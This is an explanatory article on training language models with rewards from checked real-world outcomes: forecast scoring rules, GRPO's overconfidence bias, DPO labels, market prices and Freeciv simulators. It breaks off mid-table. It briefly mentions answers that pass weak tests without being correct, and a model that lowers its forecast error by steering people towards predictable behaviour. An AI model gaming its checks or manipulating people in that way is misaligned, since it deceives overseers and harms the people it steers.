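# Verifiable outcomes as reward for training decision-making models

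## What is a verifiable outcome, and how can a model be trained on one?

A verifiable outcome is a result that a program or a fixed procedure can check after a decision. Examples include the final score of a strategy game, the profit on a stock order, and whether a bill passed by the end of March. When developers use such a result to score the earlier decision, it becomes an outcome signal. They can then train a language model on it much as they train models on mathematics problems with known answers. For mathematics and code, this technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Since 2025, several groups have applied it to strategy games and to forecasts of world events, where nobody knows the answer when the model has to choose.

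Whether an answer is verifiable can depend on how it is written. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts data as unverifiable when no "reasonably simple automatic procedure" can check the answer. By this definition, an integer is verifiable but a long proof in ordinary prose is not. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, among the available verifiers, so a proof of the same theorem can be verifiable if it is written formally.

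### Policy, reward, rollout and preference label

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Switching the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm brings more reward, so over many attempts the thermostat learns to do that.

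A policy is the rule that maps a situation to a choice. It usually gives a probability to each possible choice rather than one fixed answer. In a language model, the situation is the prompt, the choice is the text it writes, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt or starting state to the end. For a forecast, that is some reasoning and a probability, and for a game it may be a hundred turns of moves. A preference label records which of two answers, decisions or positions is better, but not by how much.

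Unlike the thermostat, which starts from random behaviour, a language model already has abilities worth keeping. Developers therefore commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. A coefficient, β, sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

### Three sources of reward

People can supply the reward by judging answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for instance to compare two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Developers then usually train a separate reward model on the human labels, and it scores new answers in place of the labellers.

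A language model can also act as the judge. The attraction is price: Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates $1 to $10 or more for one piece of human preference data and less than a cent for a model's. An old rule of thumb in the same lecture is that human labels have much noise and little bias, and model labels the reverse. (The lecture also cites research that found models to be inconsistent evaluators, which fits the rule badly, and prone to favour their own writing.)

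A language model used to judge decisions can be misled by how good a position currently looks. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models which of two positions in Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, would lead to the better final score. When the position with the higher current score also finished ahead, the models chose correctly 77–82% of the time. When it finished behind, they were right only 26–34% of the time, well below chance. A warning in the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised the strongest models only to 32–38%. A judge of this kind sees only the position that the player already saw, so the same attractive score misleads both.

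A checked result adds information about what happened. In textbook cases the check is trivial. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where the reward is 1 if the number extracted from the model's answer equals 77. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists the advantages of such a check: the program returns the same score every time, takes very little compute, and isn't affected by flattery, as a learned scorer can be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives only one way for such a reward to fail, which is an answer that passes the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests. But rewards based on real-world outcomes can also fail in another way, because a program can calculate a profit correctly and still reward a bad decision that got lucky.

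Training runs often mix sources of reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) scored forecasts against real events. Their system for large runs also deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations.

### A shop places an order

Suppose a shop buys a product at 6 per unit and sells it at 10. It must order in the morning, and whatever it has not sold by evening is worthless. Its profit is

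10 × (units sold) − 6 × (units ordered),

where the units sold are the order or the demand, whichever is smaller. One day the demand turns out to be 100. An order of 80 sells out and earns 800 − 480 = 320. An order of 120 leaves 20 units on the shelf and earns 1,000 − 720 = 280.

This single outcome, a demand of 100 units, gives a reward of 320 for ordering 80 units, a reward of 280 for ordering 120, and the preference label "80 is better than 120." The label omits the size of the difference, so it would be the same if ordering 120 had bankrupted the shop. Both rewards also depend on the assumption that customers would have wanted 100 units whichever order the shop placed.

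This is the newsvendor problem in operations research, and it has an exact solution when the shop knows how demand varies. The best order is the quantity that demand has a (10 − 6)/10, or 40%, chance of falling below. If demand is spread evenly between 50 and 150 units, the best order is 90 units. The table compares three orders under that assumption.

| Order | Profit at demand 100 | Profit at demand 130 | Average profit |
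|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 320 | 320 | 275 |
| 90 | 360 | 360 | 280 |
| 120 | 280 | 480 | 235 |

On a day when demand is 130, the label reverses, and ordering 120 beats ordering 80. This happens whenever demand exceeds 104, which is on about 46% of days, even though 80 is clearly the better policy. On the day when demand was 100, the most profitable order was exactly 100, but nobody had grounds that morning to choose 100 over 90.

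### The training loop

Training repeats five steps: situation, choice, outcome, score and update. In the shop, the situation is a prompt with past sales, prices and perhaps the weather forecast. The model writes several rollouts for the same morning, each ending in an order. Once the demand is known, the program calculates the profit from each order. With just the two orders above, the average reward is 300, so the order of 80 is 20 above average and the order of 120 is 20 below. The update changes the model's weights to make the text that led to 80 a little more probable in such a situation, and the text that led to 120 a little less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is based on this kind of comparison within a group. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pair "80 over 120" and doesn't need a numerical reward.

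The model never receives the right answer. It gets scores only for the orders it tried, so if no rollout tries 90, there is no reward for 90. Telling the model how it did is also not enough to train it. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave language models the same ordering problem for 15 rounds and, from the second round onward, reported the last order, the actual demand and the profit. Such feedback is only in the prompt and is lost when the conversation ends, whereas training changes the model's weights.

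*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the loop on real events, one day at a time. The system draws on 72 websites to generate about 2,000 yes-or-no questions and keeps 500. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. At 20:00 the model receives questions that should resolve the next day. It must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores the whole rollout. At 20:30 the following evening, programs written for each source look up what happened. The system leaves out questions that still have no answer, fills in the reward for the others and updates the model.

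### How forecasts and decisions differ from mathematics and code

The FutureWorld schedule shows that verifiable outcomes differ in how long they take to arrive. A program can check a sum immediately, but it has to wait a day to check a prediction of tomorrow's temperature. In a long game, the delay also makes it harder to tell which moves led to the result. Liu and colleagues' agent plays up to 120 turns, and a single final score serves as feedback on all of them.

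Chance also makes outcomes harder to use as rewards. Unlike a correct proof, which is correct every time it is checked, a sensible order loses money on some days. Forecasts are even harder to grade, because a probability of 70% is not simply right or wrong, whether or not the event happens. Forecasting researchers therefore use proper scoring rules, formulas that give the highest average score when the forecaster reports its true belief. Turtel and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that standard GRPO-style updates, when applied to noisy events, could push a model into extreme overconfidence, gibberish or collapse.

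A model's prediction may also affect the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A forecast that affects the outcome can still come true. Economists showed in the 1950s that if the outcome responds continuously to the published number, at least one number will be correct after publication. But this influence complicates training, because a model can lower its error either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and a reward for accuracy reinforces both.

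These issues do not arise when a model forecasts events that are already over, because its answers cannot change them. They matter in games, where opponents react to each move, and in live use.

### Environments, clocks and data sets

Developers can obtain outcomes from a simulated environment or a historical one. In a simulated environment, a program produces the consequences of each decision. Liu and colleagues' Freeciv system can restore a saved position, try a different decision and continue the game from there, which is impossible with a real past decision. A historical environment consists of records. For their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues collected 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

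The date they drew is the decision time, when the model must choose, and no information from after that time may reach it. This rule takes effort to enforce with historical records, because the answer already exists and may be in the same archive as the question. A language model may also have seen the answer during its original training, which covers a large part of the internet up to a date called the training cutoff. Asking it to "forecast" an election from before the cutoff tests its memory. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their model, Qwen3-32B, only on events that resolved after its cutoff.

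A resolver, which can be a person, a program or a separate model, must also establish what happened. *Future-as-Label* uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike a model used as a judge, it never sees the forecasts. It reads sources from after the event and decides only whether the event occurred, and a formula then scores the forecast. Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's mistakes therefore only add noise. That is true if the mistakes are random, but a resolver that regularly mistook vague announcements for a "yes" would train the policy to predict "yes" on such questions, even without seeing any forecasts.

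Finally, developers divide the data by use. The training set supplies the rewards that change the model's weights. Developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training, which version to keep, and which settings to use, but not to change the weights. They should use the test set only for the final measurement. If they choose among ten versions by their test scores, they are using the test set as a validation set.

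*Future-as-Label* has 5,120 training questions and two test sets. One test set has 500 questions made by the same automatic procedure as the training questions, and the other has 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. The study deliberately has no validation set, because the team fixed the training procedure beforehand and did not use results to select anything. Training forecasts run to 30 January 2025 and test forecasts start on 1 February. Some questions take several weeks to resolve, so the outcomes of the last training questions can fall within the test period. The 2025 study had a stricter rule that every test forecast had to come after the last training question had resolved.

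### Luck, leakage and overfitting

A perfectly accurate outcome signal can still teach a model the wrong thing. In the shop, comparing an order of 80 with one of 120 gives the wrong label on 46 days in 100 because of luck. This is usually manageable, because the better order comes out ahead over enough independent days.

Training on more days does not prevent look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the decision time reaches the model or its training signal. Suppose the morning prompt accidentally includes a monthly summary from the shop's records that shows the day's demand. The policy learns to look up that demand and order exactly that amount. It earns 400 on the day with a demand of 100 and does equally well on every historical test with the same leak. In real use, the day's demand is not yet recorded in the morning, so the policy cannot look it up.

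Overfitting can happen even without such a mistake. A model that sees the same days again and again can memorize that demand was 100 on 14 March, which doesn't help it make decisions on other days. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Developers can also cause overfitting by hand if they try fifty versions of a policy on one stretch of history and keep the version that happened to suit it.

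## How is an uncertain outcome turned into a reward?

A shop's profit is already a number, so a program can use it directly as the reward. A forecast needs a formula to turn the stated probability and the outcome into a reward. Training moves the model towards stating whatever probability gets the highest average reward, so a badly chosen formula will train it to misstate its probabilities.

### The Brier and log rewards

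Let p be the reported probability and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between them. Since a low score is good, the reward is its negative:

Brier reward = −(p − y)²

The log reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast that gives an event probability p receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

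Suppose the event has a 70% chance, given everything the model can know. A report of 0.7 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not, which averages −0.21. A report of 1 earns 0 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, which averages −0.30. The table adds two more reports and, for comparison, a reward based on the absolute difference between p and y.

| Reported probability | Average Brier reward | Average log reward | Average of −(distance) |
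|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1 | −0.30 | minus infinity | −0.30 |

The expected Brier and log rewards are both highest when the model reports the true value of 0.7, which makes them proper scoring rules. The expected distance reward is highest for a report of 1, so a model trained on it would learn to round every chance above 50% up to 100%.

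None of this depends on the number 0.7. If the true probability is q, the average Brier reward is

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this split to train agents to estimate their own chance of success. The term q(1 − q), which is 0.21 in the example, is the randomness of the event, and no report can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the report p equals the true probability q. For the log reward, the slope of the average reward with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = q.

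A proper score also rewards research. Suppose an event has either a 90% or a 50% chance of happening, both equally likely, and a search would reveal which. Without the search, the best report is 0.7, which scores −0.21 on average. With the search, the best report is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which score −0.09 and −0.25 on average, or −0.17 overall. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to train a model that searches a dated news archive before it forecasts. It also scores forecasts of the same event from several dates against the event's one outcome, which gives 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events. The score is proper at each date, but a surprising outcome affects all of that event's forecasts, so the tasks provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate events would.

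In practice the two rewards differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier reward never falls below −1, but the log reward has no lower limit, so training code needs to impose one by putting a floor on the probability inside the log. The floor makes the rule slightly improper. With Ye and colleagues' floor of 0.001, the best report for an event with a 0.05% chance is 0, because reporting 0 and reporting 0.05% bring the same penalty if the event happens. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, found that training was more stable with the Brier reward, perhaps because it is bounded.

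An answer without a readable probability needs a reward too. In their 2025 outcome-based experiments, Turtel and colleagues gave such answers −1, the worst Brier reward, during training. In evaluation, they counted them as a loss of 0.25. If they had used a reward of −0.25 in training, a blank answer would have received the same reward as a forecast of 50%.

Extra terms in the reward can undo the guarantee that the true probability is the best report. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes an optional term, 4p(1 − p), where p is the reported probability. The term is largest at 50% and keeps reports away from 0% and 100%. If it were added to the Brier reward with a weight of 0.1, the best report for a 70% chance would fall to about 64%.

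### How GRPO can reward overconfidence

GRPO's comparison within a group gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if the update makes that text more probable. The standard formula is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and a common variant leaves out the division:

advantage = reward − group mean.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Dividing by it gives every question's updates a similar size, which stabilizes training. But it also creates a bias when outcomes are uncertain, and this bias appears even in a group of two answers.

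Take the event with a 70% chance again, and suppose one answer is 0.7 and the other 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

When the event happens, 0.9 wins by a little, and when it doesn't, 0.9 loses by a lot. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them, so it is 0.04 in one case and 0.16 in the other, and division turns both advantages into 1. The small win now counts as much as the big loss. Since the event usually happens, the overconfident answer comes out ahead. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which is larger by a factor of √2 here. The average is then +0.28.)

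The update therefore reinforces the wrong answer even though the reward is proper. The Brier reward is proper because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and division removes that heavy penalty.

Ye and colleagues derive what happens in large groups. With division, training no longer aims at the true probability of each outcome. It aims at that probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. If half the answers are 0.7 and half are 0.9, the new target is

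(0.7/0.04) / (0.7/0.04 + 0.3/0.16) ≈ 0.90.

The updates therefore train the model as if the event had a 90% chance. Once the answers have moved up to 0.9 and 0.95, the same calculation gives a target of 0.97, so the error compounds. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion may instead flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Experiments on the bias

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the effect with a log reward. To measure calibration error, they sorted forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and took the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.

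The synthetic data had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. The "language model" was minimal and only had to pick a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. With division, it ended at 0.99 for every category with a "yes" rate above one half and at 0.01 for every category with a rate below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without division, because its 99% forecasts were right about 75% of the time.

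In a test on real data, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a large CRISPR experiment. The model had to estimate how likely it was that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes held out of training, GRPO's calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without. Two other algorithms that do not divide, PPO and RLOO, scored 0.038 and 0.040. The 0.292 figure reflects prolonged training, because they measured it at the step that suited the other methods, long after the validation reward for GRPO with division had started to fall. A developer who stopped earlier would have done better.

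Forecasts of world events show the same pattern. When Turtel and colleagues trained with division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model trained with division called the chance "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. But removing the division caused some answers to drift between English and Chinese or break into gibberish.

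Ye and colleagues ran the largest test, on a model with 106 billion parameters that chooses among two or more outcomes. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. Training on the Brier reward gave a score of 0.763 with division and 0.673 without. Part of that gap comes from invalid answers, which received the worst score. Of 3,188 answers, 121 were invalid with division and 3 without. Invalid answers affect the comparison less in the runs trained on the log reward, since both had about ten. Those runs scored 0.779 with division and 0.687 without, which is nearly the same gap.

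Accuracy barely changed in the comparisons that measured it. In the CRISPR experiment it was 67% with division and 68% without, and Ye and colleagues found no significant difference. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 both count as a correct "yes", so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the problem.

### Questions with many possible answers

A model can always give a sensible answer to a yes-or-no question by reporting the base rate, but for an open question, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, it must find a candidate before it can judge how likely that candidate is. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenForesight, a data set of about 50,000 open questions built from news articles. For each question, the model gives one answer and the probability p that it is correct. Another language model checks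 whether the answer matches the real one, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton".

The team compared three rewards:

| Reward | If the answer is correct | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier | 1 − (1 − p)² | −p² |
| Accuracy + Brier | 2 − (1 − p)² | −p² |

The accuracy reward does not depend on p, so the model can state any confidence without changing its reward. In the experiment, the model's Brier reward ended below zero, which is worse than it would have scored by stating a confidence of 0 on every question.

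The Brier reward fixed the calibration but discouraged guessing. If an answer has a chance q of being correct and the model reports that chance honestly, the average Brier reward is q². A guess with a 10% chance of being correct is therefore worth only 0.01 more than no guess. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Because it seldom tried unlikely answers, it learned little about which ones were worth trying.

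Adding the accuracy term raises the value of the same guess from 0.01 to 0.11. It doesn't distort the stated probabilities, because a correct answer earns the same extra point whatever p the model states. With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy was the highest of the three runs, and the Brier reward was as good as in the run trained on it alone. These figures come from a validation set of only 207 questions, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. Chandak and colleagues trained their final model with the combined reward on open questions and the Brier reward alone on yes-or-no questions.

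### Ranking pairs of answers for DPO

An outcome can also be used to rank two forecasts. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had a model answer each of 9,427 resolved questions twice, giving its reasoning and a probability each time. They kept only the pairs with different probabilities and labeled the answer closer to the outcome as preferred. For instance, if the event did not happen, a forecast of 4% was preferred to one of 8%.

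DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns each pair into a loss. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it is

−ln σ( β × [ ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the starting model. The coefficient β again controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and Turtel and colleagues set it to 0.1.

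A control copy of each model trained on the same texts with randomly assigned outcome labels. The copies trained on the real outcomes forecast significantly better, so the gain came from the outcomes and not just from reading more news summaries.

The pair labels have the same weakness as GRPO when it divides by the standard deviation in a group of two, because both keep only which answer was closer. If the true chance is 70%, an answer of 0.9 beats an answer of 0.7 in 70% of cases. The answer 0.9 has the higher expected Brier reward only when the true chance is above 80%, the midpoint between the two, but it wins more than half of the pair labels whenever the true chance is above 50%. Using a proper score to label the pairs doesn't help, because every score that improves as the forecast approaches the outcome ranks the two answers in the same order.

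Over many such questions, the loss is lowest when σ(…) equals 0.7. With β at 0.1, that would make the answer 0.9 about 4,800 times more probable, relative to the answer 0.7, than it was in the starting model. Real training stops long before that point, and Turtel and colleagues' models improved on average. But the forecasts of one model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, became bolder, as the calculation would suggest. The share of very good forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05, rose from 23% to 33%, and the share of very bad ones, above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Some of that boldness was justified, since the average score improved, but the results do not show how much was unjustified.

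### Should the label be the outcome or a market price?

All these methods use the outcome as the label, but a single outcome gives little information about a probability. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but a forecast of 1 would have scored better after a six, and a forecast of 0 would have scored better after any other roll. Levy prefers to reward the model for getting close to the true probability. That probability is unknown for real events, so Levy uses the price on a prediction market instead. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%.

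To measure how much noisy labels hurt training, Levy made questions with known probabilities from school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, received more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. A second version replaced the correct answer with a random draw. If the correct answer was 40, the label was 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. The best forecast of that draw is still 40, even though the label was never 40. A third version rewarded only the correct format.

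After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers solved about 75%, and the one trained on format alone solved about 67.5%. Training on random draws averaged about 65% over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That is one standard deviation below format-only training, a gap too small to support Levy's conclusion that the noise usually did active harm. The gap between random draws and correct answers is much more convincing, at four standard deviations. Levy concludes overall that models can probably learn from outcomes too, but far more slowly.

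Levy then trained models on the 512 yes-or-no questions with the most trading on Polymarket, each with a short news summary. For a price m, the reward was

m × ln p + (1 − m) × ln(1 − p),

which is the log reward averaged as if the price were the true probability. It is highest when p equals m. Models of three sizes started between about −1.7 and −1.0 and finished between about −0.4 and −0.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

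Those scores show that the small models came closer than Claude to the market's estimates, but not that they predicted events better. The models also depended heavily on their summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a market on a broken ceasefire between Israel and Iran had resolved to "yes", and a trained model answered 100% while the market stood at 0.6%.

Levy tried to train models on the outcomes of resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, letting them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The attempt failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise, but this run used different questions and information from the price-based run, as well as different labels, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing the two.

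In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division in GRPO and says that this weakens the outcome-based results. Division creates a bias towards overconfidence when the label is an outcome. When the label is a price, the answer closest to the price always gets the highest reward, and division changes only the size of the update. The random-draw runs in the arithmetic experiment therefore had both noisy labels and an update rule biased towards overconfidence.

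Division does not explain everything, because it pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, but Levy's failed models went to 50%. GRPO could not easily move them from there, because when all the answers in a group are 50%, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

Later experiments suggest that models can learn from outcomes despite the noise. Thinking Machines, Chandak and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all improved their models using outcomes without the division, with datasets ranging from about 1,000 to 50,000 events.

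### Noise against bias

Whether to use outcomes or market prices as labels depends partly on how many similar events the training data contain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this choice as a trade-off between variance and bias. A market price is less random than an outcome, but unlike the outcome it may be wrong because of thin trading, herd behaviour or traders' mistakes.

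With enough events, averaged outcomes estimate the true probability more accurately than market prices that share a bias. For an event with a 70% chance, a single outcome has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 46 percentage points, the square root of 0.21. Averaging over N independent events of the same kind reduces this to 46/√N. If the market prices all these events 5 points too low, averaging more prices doesn't reduce that error, so outcomes become more accurate after about 84 events. If the market's errors were independent from one event to the next, they would average out too, and prices could remain more accurate for any number of events.

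*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends using prices as labels for events with few precedents, such as presidential elections, and outcomes where the data contain many similar cases. It also points out that a price from some time after the question date can serve as a label, and that this label is available before the event resolves. In its example about a SpaceX launch, a price from February reflects the results of early tests that nobody knew in December, but not the luck of the final launch.

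### What can a model trained on prices learn beyond the market?

If the label is a market price and the scoring rule is proper, the model scores best on average by reporting the mean price of all questions that look alike to it. Averaging removes some of the error in prices that are off by chance, for example because few people trade, so the model can improve on the market in those cases. It can also forecast events for which no market exists.

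A model trained only on market prices cannot learn to correct a mistake that traders make regularly. If traders price a type of event at 60% and it happens 70% of the time, the model loses reward for reporting 70%. A test against prices also wouldn't show that the model had found something the market missed, because any departure from the price counts as an error. Lee and colleagues therefore advise against training on prices alone.

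Outcomes contain information that market prices lack, and there is some evidence that models can use it. Turtel and colleagues simulated bets by their outcome-trained model against Polymarket prices. Where the market put the chance between 40% and 60%, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. Overall, the market was clearly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151 against the model's 0.190. Models without this training also made money in simulated betting, though less, so outcome training explains only part of the advantage.

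A label can also combine the outcome with the market price. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work in which Halawi and colleagues accepted any forecast up to 15 points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts between 60% and 75% counted as correct, so a lucky outcome could move the target by at most 15 points. Another option is to keep the outcome as the reward and add a penalty for forecasts that differ from the market price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade.

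Taking a simple average of the outcome and the market price, for example, halves the noise of the outcome but keeps half of the market's error. With a price of 60%, the label is 80% if the event happens and 30% if it does not. If the true chance is 70%, these labels average 65%, which is 5 points too low, while the price is 10 points too low.

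## How can a simulator judge a decision?

A market price is attractive as a label because a real event happens only once and its outcome is partly luck. In a simulator, a program can reduce the luck directly. It saves the state of the simulated world, lets the model make a choice and plays on to the end. Then it restores the saved state and plays on from a different choice. It can also repeat each continuation many times and average the results.

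Suppose the shop has a simulator that draws each day's demand evenly from 50 to 150 units. An order of 80 earns 40 more on average than an order of 120. Daily results vary a lot, so the program needs about 150 simulated days for each order before a gap of 40 is twice its standard error. If it tests both orders against the same demand each day, about 75 days are enough, because some of the random variation affects both orders equally and cancels out.

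Exposing two choices to the same random events takes careful programming. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothes shop and keeps separate streams of random numbers for separate purposes. Otherwise, one extra action by the agent could shift every later random draw, and two branches would differ by more than the decision. The copy of the state must also be complete. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) uses simulated economies in which a change in interest rates acts over several quarters, so its copies include both the economy's current state and the shocks still working through it.

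### From replays to labels in Freeciv

Liu and colleagues built their Freeciv training on saved states. The agent controls one of four civilizations, and the game's built-in bots control the other three. Throughout the game, a scoreboard shows each player's score, which is based on factors such as citizens, technologies and wonders. The score on the last turn is the outcome.

The current score can be a misleading reward because a player who invests in growth may fall behind now and finish ahead. The team calls a pair of positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. They measured how common traps are in eight games, counting only pairs with a clear difference in final result.

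| Game | Visible score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | lead in the race | 8% |
| Catan | public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | value of the remaining pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | scoreboard | 26% |
| 2048 | running score | 31% |
| Go (9×9 board) | area | 39% |
| Othello | lead in discs | 68% |

Freeciv traps become rarer as a game goes on, because less time remains for an investment to pay off. Early in the game, 55% of the pairs are traps, but near the end only 8% are.

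The team then trained a judge to see past the scoreboard:

1. They saved positions from recorded games.
2. From each position they played eight branches to the end with different random seeds. Bots controlled every civilization, including the one whose position they wanted to value.
3. They averaged that civilization's eight final scores to get the position's value.
4. They paired positions from different games, at most ten turns apart, and kept a pair only if the two values differed by more than twice their pooled standard error. With a pooled error of 2.5 points, for instance, they would drop any pair less than 5 points apart.
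5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 10,800 pairs to predict which position had the higher value.

Some pairs came from the agent's own games. Each of these games had only one ending, so the team couldn't estimate the error and required a gap of at least six points instead. Both rules reduce wrong labels, but they also exclude pairs with close scores, so the judge's accuracy was measured on fairly clear cases.

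On trap pairs from held-out games, the judge was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 26–34% for the untrained models. It also beat the untrained models on ordinary pairs, with 88% correct, so it had not simply learned to pick the player who was behind. Its accuracy on trap pairs was 69% without the score numbers and 11% with only the score numbers, so the useful information was in the rest of the description, which lists gold, technologies, cities and units. Under a set of rules not used in its training, its accuracy on trap pairs fell to 59%.

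To test whether the replay results mattered or any labels would have worked as well, the team trained two copies of the judge on the same 3,592 pairs. One copy learned from the replay results and the other from the preferences of GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model. On held-out traps, the replay-trained copy scored 0.610 and the other scored 0.391. GPT-5.6-sol itself scored 0.330, so the copy trained on its preferences had largely learned its mistake. The team trained each copy only once, and the two confidence intervals just touch, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the rest of the study.

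Comparing positions also worked better than predicting their scores. A version of the same model trained to predict the final score got 52% of trap pairs right, while the judge got 69% of the same pairs right. The score-predicting model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values for positions in its training data and 0.16 for new ones. It may have done worse because it had less data to learn from. Each of its 2,583 positions gave it one target, while a judge can learn from many pairs of the same positions.

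### Spreading credit across a game

If the final score is the only reward, GRPO gives every decision in a rollout the same advantage, so a good opening and a later blunder get equal credit for a win. A group whose rollouts all end with the same score gives no training signal, like the group of identical 50% forecasts. Raghuvanshi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model in their simulated shop. The untrained model almost always lost money, and the official score counts every loss as zero, so the model learned nothing in the first four training steps. They then let the training reward go below zero, so that small losses scored higher than large ones.

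A dense reward instead gives feedback at every step. Liu and colleagues get one from a judge that only compares pairs by having it compare the current position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. If the references finished with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and the judge gives the current position an average 50% chance of beating them, its estimated value is 25, the midpoint of the list.

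The reward comes from changes in this estimate. Let V(t) be the estimated value at step t and T the last step. The credit for the decision at step t is

V(t+1) − V(t) + λ × [V(t+2) − V(t+1)] + λ² × [V(t+3) − V(t+2)] + …

and the sum ends with λ^(T−t) × [final score − V(T)], which corrects the last estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count.

In an example game with two decisions, the first raises the estimated value from 20 to 26 and the second lowers it to 22, the final score. Other rollouts from the same start average 20.

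| Decision | End-of-game reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (20 to 26) | +2 | +2 | +2.4 | +6 |
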